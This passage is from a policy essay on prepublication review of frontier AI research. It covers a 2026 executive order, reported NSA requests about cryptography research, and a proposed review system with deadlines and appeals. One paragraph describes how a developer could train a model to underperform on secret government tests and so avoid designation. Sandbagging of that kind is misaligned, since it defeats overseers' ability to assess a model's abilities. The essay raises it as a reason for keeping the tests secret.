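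The critics are therefore right about how the releases worked in June, but they overstate the order's role. The pressure came from export control law and from requests not based on published rules, and the administration could have used both without the order. The claim that the President acted without explicit authority from Congress is stronger for the request to OpenAI than for the controls on Anthropic, because export controls rest on a statute, even if Congress did not write it with AI models in mind.

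Submitting a model for review seems to be voluntary, but it is doubtful that the decision to release it remains so if officials object. Inman's warning to scientists in 1982 was weaker because it concerned restrictions that the government might impose later. By the time OpenAI received its request, the Commerce Department had already taken a competitor's models off the market.

Companies also have reasons other than fear to join such a scheme. Just Security, a legal website, notes that companies often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and advises looking at how the order empowers both the industry and the White House. A developer can learn of a dangerous ability before its customers do, have a say in which partners receive the model early, and later point out that the government saw the model before release. These benefits might attract companies without any threat. Because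 the threat and the benefits arrived within the same month, the companies' cooperation cannot show which mattered more.

Conner wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote to overrule him. That would formally be more compulsory than the present order, but a company might still be better off because it would know the limits of the power and could challenge its use. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable rules in June.

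### Secret rules and small developers

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups on the left and the right objected to the framework's secrecy and wanted the White House to publish it. The companies that had read the rules were large, and the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law on these matters.

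A large developer that has read the framework can plan a release around it, while a small one cannot tell whether its next model is likely to be covered, how long officials would take to decide, or what security it would have to offer them. Investors and customers may also prefer a company with a known route through the review.

Rules for the most capable models could also matter to small developers. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months, so their developers could reach a fixed threshold soon after the leaders. Review before release is also most valuable for these developers, since they cannot withdraw a model afterwards. The order's sequence suits them poorly because it assumes that a model goes to trusted partners first, and a developer who simply posts the weights online skips that stage.

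There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid designation, while leaving its other hacking skills intact. The tasks might also reveal which systems the NSA considers vulnerable, or methods the agency itself uses. Publishing old tasks after replacing them would reduce the risk of such training, but the old tasks could still reveal those systems or methods.

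These reasons do not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The order calls for classifying only the benchmark, not the rules on how to apply, how long an answer takes, how officials choose partners and what happens in a disagreement. Britain's DSMA Committee deals with secrets every day and still publishes its notices and procedures. The US government could also publish its procedures while keeping its test questions classified. Whether to publish a precise numerical threshold is harder to decide, because it would help small developers prepare but would also give a developer a score to aim just below.

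The choice of partners most needs public rules, because early access to a powerful model is valuable. Conner imagines an administration that treats the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, and a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened, but with neither the rules nor the decisions published, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it did.

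### Papers and training methods

Section 3 covers only AI models, so a paper on how a company trained its model falls outside the review. The word "publication" appears in the clause against licensing, but there it refers to publishing a model.

Other parts of the policy bear more directly on research. Reviewers who ask how a company trained its model may learn its methods, but the order gives them no role in deciding whether the company publishes those methods. A clearinghouse led by the Treasury collects and checks software flaws and coordinates their repair. A flaw is a kind of research result, but the clearinghouse aims to distribute the repair rather than to review an article about the flaw. NSPM-11 directs agencies to help companies secure their data centres, which could protect training methods from theft but would not affect what a company chose to publish.

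At the end of 2026 the government became involved in unpublished cryptography research, as it had in the 1970s. On 30 November Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems central to post-quantum cryptography, the newer codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Two days later the NSA disclosed that AI companies had privately told the government about other discoveries, which affected some codes already in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that a US official would not name the companies. At least one company had therefore shared a dangerous result with the government before making it public.

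The government's assessment was hard to interpret. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the two statements address different questions. Current codes may be safe today, but an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the codes. On that view, withholding a discovery gives organisations time to change their codes, but it cannot protect messages an adversary has already copied.

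According to Lausson's *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks to suspend their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted to take over the work. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), which cites the Financial Times among others, says the NSA asked the companies to either pause the research or restrict it to small teams. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December.

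If the reports are accurate, the NSA's request for a pause went further than its request in 1981, which was only to see finished papers. A pause stops the research before there is a paper to review, as the flu researchers' own pause did in 2012. Section 3 does not cover requests to pause research, so its 30-day limit does not apply. The companies can legally decline, but the NSA's director also decides which of their future models are covered.

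## How prepublication review of AI research could work

Executive Order 14409 provides a way for AI companies to show the government a model before release, but no way for researchers to submit a paper that explains how to build one. Reviewing such papers is worthwhile only if withholding some of them does more good than harm. Researchers began debating whether it does while AI research was still mostly open.

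### Arguments about openness

In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined what would happen if developers published their algorithms and source code as soon as they could. He expected mostly good effects at first, because more people could use existing ideas at little cost. But he worried that openness would make the race closer in the last stage before someone builds AI far more capable than people, because only computing power and data would separate developers who had the same algorithms. If making a finished system safe took six more months, a developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. Developers would face the same choice over a safeguard that made the system run a hundred times slower.

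Bostrom also saw drawbacks to secrecy. A company that alone knows a crucial method might keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and secrecy prevents outsiders from finding and correcting mistakes. He favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, and mainly doubted whether developers should share science and source code late in the race. Publishing is less risky early on, he argued, because the ideas would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. A developer could start open and close later, but others would then have little reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share. OpenAI roughly followed this course. Bostrom described openness as part of its brand, and six years later it withheld GPT-4's training method.

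In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a result helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. How much it helps either group depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a defence exists and how hard it is to put in place. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. A paper's central idea may help a strong laboratory that had narrowly missed it, while the code helps less skilled users and the weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

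Researchers who find software flaws usually publish them after warning the manufacturer. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this custom was often sensible, because someone else would probably find the flaw anyway, and a repair often takes only weeks and can reach users automatically. In 2003 a computer security researcher followed the same custom with locks, publishing a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

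Much AI misuse resembles the lock problem because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion does not by itself justify withholding research.

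Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that publishing is acceptable because another group will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The question is useful because every group might otherwise publish because it expects the others to. But a researcher who stays silent while everyone else publishes protects nobody. The advice suits a body that can influence most of a field better than it suits one author, which is an argument for a common reviewer.

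### Guidance for conferences and one institute's silence

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) advised conferences and journals to set up a separate review for papers that pose a significant risk, because judging whether a paper is dangerous takes different skills from judging whether it is correct. These reviewers could suggest cutting passages, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. They should not rely on authors' accounts of the risks, since authors would soon learn to play them down.

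The guidance acknowledged that referees were already overworked, that slow reviews would cause resentment, and that a review that missed a danger could falsely reassure everyone. It also suggested that the field consider an advisory board like the one that reviewed the bird flu papers. But that board had reversed its advice, so nobody knew whether the scientists would have complied with its original request.

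The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, adopted a much stricter rule for its own work. It announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. The main reason was that a theoretical insight about safety might also help people build more powerful AI, and that this could take five or ten years to become clear.

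MIRI used two examples from mathematics to illustrate the problem of judging which insights are safe to publish. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed bounds on the error, makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster, so an insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to consider the dangers of an idea before mentioning it. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems.

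Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress in this research. MIRI also quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Many ambitious research programmes fail even when they publish their work, so secrecy may not have been the cause. But outside critics might have found the weak points earlier, and nobody can check this while most of the work remains unpublished.

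### Proposals backed by law

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make government review compulsory. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would have the government approve new models and classify research, so that researchers could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international body divide restricted AI research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and open it to the body's review, and would ban "prohibited" research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require high-risk organisations to submit results before publication so that officials could check them for restricted work.

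The argument for acting this strongly is that the effects of delay may be irreversible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists continued progress in algorithms among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. This is presumably because better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, and chips are easier to control than ideas. Barnett adds that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return will come.

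A compulsory system could bind companies that would refuse a voluntary request, but it would need legislation and would face the constitutional objection that the Justice Department raised against the export rules in 1978. Officials would also have to define dangerous AI research precisely enough to punish people for disclosing it, which is much harder than defining a bomb design. Voluntary review could begin without a new law, and it would show how well anyone can define dangerous research before a mistake could send an author to prison.

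### Objections to withholding papers

When fewer people can read a paper, fewer can find its errors. This matters most for claims about safety. Bostrom pointed out that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its ability, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Still, a review that delays a few papers for a few months removes much less scrutiny than companies' present secrecy does, and the reviewers provide some scrutiny themselves. This argument would fail if companies began to cite the review as a reason to publish less.

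Withholding could also slow safety research, since academics who study how models go wrong need to know how companies train them. But Bostrom suggested that because safety work was likely to be fairly open anyway, general openness might speed up other AI research more and leave less time to prepare. If so, withholding powerful training methods could help safety research keep up, but only if safety findings continue to circulate.

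The third objection is harder to answer because a company advised not to publish a discovery can still use it to build its next model. Bostrom noted that if developers had to make every discovery themselves, a group's chance of winning the race would rise more than in proportion to its size. Setting an expiry date on each delay would limit the company's advantage, as would sharing the result with a few other qualified laboratories. A voluntary reviewer could also ask the company not to use the method in the meantime, but could not force it to agree and would have trouble verifying that it had complied.

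### Does AI meet Wallerstein's conditions?

Wallerstein thought the cryptography review suited a small field with an expert government reviewer and few problem papers. AI as a whole is far too large to meet the first condition. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions to its main track in 2025, whereas cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year in 1982.

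Far fewer developers build the most capable models. Roughly ten are at or near the frontier: the five American companies that have agreed to government testing, Meta, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. An agency could telephone all of them in a morning, but it would not reach every researcher that way, since OpenAI alone employs thousands of people.

The government has only some of the expertise needed to review AI research. The NSA can judge papers on cryptography and cyberattacks, but no agency has comparable experience building frontier models, so officials would often know less than a paper's authors about whether a new training method mattered. The authors might not know either, because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the field has no strong basis for predicting how changing what goes into a model will affect what it can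 do.

How often reviewers would object to a paper depends on what they count as a problem. Basic AI research usually produces techniques with many uses, as Bostrom observed, and the same training method may improve a model's skill at both medicine and hacking. Reviewers who objected to every paper that could make models more capable would object to much of the field's work. They could keep objections rare only by looking for a few specified dangers.

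### Illustration: how many disputes would reviewers face?

If reviewers received 1,000 papers a year and objected to 4 to 7 per cent of them, as in the cryptography review, there would be 40 to 70 disputes a year. If each took an appeal panel two days, the panel would sit for 80 to 140 days a year. That would be a heavy load for busy scientists but feasible for a paid panel.

Several of these assumptions are weak. The lower rate comes from two papers in 46, and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 per cent, or between 5 and 150 disputes. Some objections would never reach a panel, since the NSA and the authors settled both of those early cases. But the NSA was mostly protecting its own work with codes, and a reviewer with wider concerns would probably object more often. The number of papers matters even more. At the same rates, submissions to NeurIPS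 alone would produce at least 800 to 1,400 disputes a year.

### A few companies or the whole field?

A review limited to the leading companies would be manageable, and reviewers could learn how each company trains its models. These companies also have the computing power to show that a method works at large scale, which is often what a rival most wants to know.

But these companies already keep their most valuable training methods secret. Reviewers would mainly see papers that a company was already willing to publish, so the review might change little. An academic is more likely than a company to publish a powerful method before anyone has considered its dangers. Outsiders can also reproduce work that a company has withheld, as the two students at Brown did when they rebuilt GPT-2. A review of the whole field would cover such people, but harmless papers would overwhelm the reviewers, and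 the process would burden authors who have the most to lose from delay.

A mixed system could avoid much of this. The leading companies would submit all their papers in certain areas for review, and conference organisers would refer doubtful papers from everyone else. Gregory Breit used journal editors this way in 1940. If NeurIPS referred one submission in a hundred, it would send the reviewers about 200 papers. Organisers would need some training to recognise dangerous papers.

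### Illustration: how likely is it that everyone stays silent?

Suppose that *n* groups have the same result and each withholds it independently with probability *q*. The result stays unpublished only if all of them withhold it, which has probability *q*ⁿ. With five groups that are each 90 per cent likely to withhold it, this probability is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With ten groups it falls to 0.35. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten withhold the result, each would have to be about 99 per cent likely to do so.

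In practice, the groups would not be equally reliable. If one is certain to publish, as Frédéric Joliot was in April 1939, the probability that all stay silent is zero, however careful the others are. The probability also falls over time. If each group has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent for one year, the chance that all five stay silent for three years is only about 21 per cent. The formula also leaves out leaks, and it overstates the danger if some of the groups have not yet made the discovery.

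The groups' decisions may not be independent. One group's publication gives the others a reason to publish, as Joliot's did for Enrico Fermi. Trust in a common reviewer can instead lead all of them to withhold a result. If there is a 90 per cent chance that all five groups accept the reviewer's advice to withhold, the result stays unpublished with probability 0.9, compared with 0.59 if each group independently has a 90 per cent chance of withholding it. A common reviewer is therefore more effective than five separate internal reviews of the same quality, provided that the companies trust it.

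### Which results to submit, and when

The reviewers should publish a short list of subjects, as Britain's DSMA Committee does with its standing notices. The American press followed a narrow code of this kind fairly well in the Second World War. For AI, the list might cover:

- working details of attacks on software or codes that defenders have not yet repaired
- methods of giving a model abilities that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons
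- techniques for removing a model's safeguards or copying a closed model from its answers
- training methods that let a developer reach a dangerous ability with far less computing power

The last subject needs a threshold, because almost every paper on training claims some saving. If the staff asked only for papers that report at least a tenfold saving, they would leave out routine work. But they would also miss two papers that each report a fourfold saving and together give a sixteenfold one, so they should be free to ask for papers below the threshold.

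Within these subjects, reviewers would apply Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, asking whether likely attackers already have the knowledge, whether they could use it, and whether publication would help defenders enough to compensate. They should also compare the full paper with a shortened version, since removing the code may reduce the risk enough.

Authors should submit a paper for review before they send it to anyone outside their organisation. The 1981 cryptography rules let researchers send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time, but AI researchers often post papers online before any referee has read them. Ralph Merkle's draft shows that a request not to publish can achieve little once colleagues have copies. Authors could also ask for advice before starting a project, as the flu board's chairman wished someone had done. This should be optional, because a proposal may not reveal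 where the work will lead, as with RSA.

### Who reads the papers

Breit's committee relied on working physicists, and an AI review would likewise need people who can judge training methods. A small permanent staff of AI researchers could read most of the papers, and NSA specialists could review those on cryptography and cyberattacks. Employees of rival companies should not take part, because the papers may contain trade secrets.

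The staff who review papers should have no say in which models the government designates for review or which companies receive contracts. In 1940 most of the people who reviewed fission papers were also advising the government on what research to fund, so authors had reason to please them. The NSA has a similar conflict today because its director decides which models are covered. The agency could advise on papers without running the review.

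Some reviewers need security clearances high enough to see the evidence behind a warning, which neither the cryptography study group nor the flu board could see. Most papers would raise no questions involving secret information, so most reviewers could work without a clearance and the programme could recruit them faster.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that automated classifiers could speed up such a review. They could sort papers by subject and put the most urgent first. They should not clear papers on their own, because a classifier trained on known dangers is likely to miss the kind of "blockbuster" that the NSA feared in 1982. Papers under review also need protection, since a collection of the field's most dangerous unpublished results would attract spies. WHO let its advisers read the flu manuscripts only under tight security, and reviewers of AI research could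 similarly read the most sensitive papers on the author's premises without taking copies.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

The staff should give a first answer within ten working days and a final one within 30 calendar days. If they miss the deadline, the author should treat the paper as cleared. Leonard Adleman's grant allowed 60 days in 1980, but AI research moves faster, and officials have only 30 days to test a whole model under the 2026 order. For urgent cases, such as when a rival is about to publish, the reviewers should have someone on duty at all times, as the DSMA Committee does.

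A reviewer who objects to a paper should identify the passage, describe the kind of harm and propose the smallest change that would prevent it. If the reason for the objection is secret, the staff should tell the author so and show the evidence to the appeal panel.

That panel could have five members, as in the 1981 design, but scientific societies rather than a presidential adviser should choose the majority, from people who can obtain security clearances. The members should decide within two weeks. Their opinion would remain advisory, and because the author could still publish, they would have a strong reason to explain it well.

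Each year the programme should report how many papers it received, how many it objected to, and how often authors published against its advice. The NSA stopped giving exact figures for the cryptography review, and without them authors cannot tell whether an objection to their paper is unusual.

### Credit for authors and dates for release

Researchers no longer have to give anyone a paper to get the dated proof of priority that Victor Weisskopf proposed in 1939. A program computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the paper's file and a secret random number, and the author posts the hash publicly. After publication, anyone with the file and the number can compute the hash again and confirm that the author had the paper when the hash was posted. Changing even one word produces a different hash, so the author cannot add discoveries later.

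Doctoral students also need publications to get jobs, so an AI programme could adopt Leo Szilard's idea of compensation and extend their funding when review delays their papers. Reviewers could tell employers, without giving details, that a student had done important work.

Delays should normally end after six months, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones in four to seven months. A training method may stay secret longer, so the panel should be able to approve one extension. If someone else publishes an equivalent result, the delay should end immediately.

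For each delay, the reviewers should also say who will use the time and for what purpose. The flu board's chairman had vaccine developers in mind, but extra time would not help defenders against some results. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. If an AI paper contained a recipe that likewise helped only attackers, the panel could recommend withholding that part indefinitely and reviewing the decision every year. Unlike the renewal of a US secrecy order, this decision would not rest with the agency that wanted secrecy.

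### A separate route for safety findings

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it did not reveal too much else. Papers that report a fault in a model, a failed safeguard or a better way to monitor AI should therefore go to separate reviewers, who would presume in favour of publication and answer within five working days. They could ask an author to withhold the working steps of an attack until the developer had fixed the fault, but not the finding that the fault exists. Software researchers already work this way when they warn a manufacturer before publishing.

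Outside evaluators should be able to use this route without a company's approval, because a company might otherwise describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one. An author could also present a powerful training method as safety research to get a faster review. The readers should therefore choose the route based on the paper's content, and send mixed papers to the ordinary review.

MIRI's argument applies to these mixed cases, in which a better understanding of how a model reasons might also help someone make it more capable. Reviewers could let the author share such a paper with safety researchers at several companies and universities before general release. A paper can lose its exemption from export controls when its readership is limited, as happened in the flu case, so the Commerce Department would have to decide whether AI papers shared this way keep the exemption before the first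 one went to a foreign reader.

### Competition law

Companies may also worry about breaking competition law if they withhold results together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an order against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send x-rays to insurers. The dentists said they were protecting patients from careless decisions about treatment, but the Court rejected this justification. An agreement among leading AI companies to hide training methods could harm customers and smaller rivals, whatever its effect on safety.

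The safest arrangement is for each company to deal with the reviewers separately and make its own decision about each paper. The reviewers should not reveal what other companies have submitted or promised. Even this may not remove the antitrust risk, because courts can treat separate deals through one intermediary as a single agreement if each company joined expecting its rivals to join too. The law therefore discourages coordination that would make companies more likely to withhold results together.

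The US government could get round the problem by using the Defense Production Act, which allows it to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. It used the Act in 2020 to coordinate pandemic supplies. Officials must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and the competition authorities supervise the agreement. For AI papers, such an agreement should cover only the listed subjects and exclude prices, products and release dates.

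Legal protection in the United States would not bind competition authorities abroad. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies would also want advice from European officials before joining a review system.

### Employees who change jobs

Prepublication review cannot stop researchers from taking what they know about a model to a new employer. Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns among the ways that ideas spread between laboratories. California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

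Companies can still use confidentiality agreements and trade secret law to protect documents and specific methods. These tools protect general knowledge poorly, such as which approaches failed and which are worth trying. A departing researcher can save a rival months of work with a hint about this and may not realize it.

A company should therefore let fewer people know about a withheld method during the delay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that training and exit briefings are common in fields that handle sensitive information. A company could remind departing staff which results it has agreed to withhold and when they will become public. The end date would help, because it is more reasonable to ask people to keep quiet for six months than for a whole career. But these measures keep colleagues from checking the work, so a company should reserve them for the few papers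 that reviewers have objected to.

### Developers abroad

Foreign developers can publish whatever an American review persuades others to withhold. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without revealing the details of its training. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable results on several tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers. It may not have used the same method as OpenAI, but other developers no longer needed OpenAI to publish its method to build a model of this kind.

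Reviewers should find out how close foreign groups are to publishing the same result before they ask for a delay. Shevlane and Dafoe would not consider the chance that others will publish, which makes sense if those others will follow the same policy. When they will not, ignoring them sets the author back without protecting anyone. If a Chinese laboratory is likely to publish within weeks, the reviewers might ask only for enough time to warn the people at risk.

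Friendly countries also need an agreement with Washington. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even a review of "American" companies would cover work done in Britain. After Ron Fouchier's experience with Dutch export law, British researchers would want to know beforehand whether submitting a paper could lead their government to claim control over it. The British government could take part in the review, use the same list of subjects, and have its own scientists on the appeal panel.

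Persuading a company such as DeepSeek to take part would be harder, because it attracts users by releasing its models openly. Weart's account of Joliot's refusal suggests that an invitation to Chinese researchers should come from scientists they respect and arrive before they have a finished paper. The invitation would have to offer them something in return, such as early warning of flaws in their own models, because they would gain nothing by protecting an American lead.
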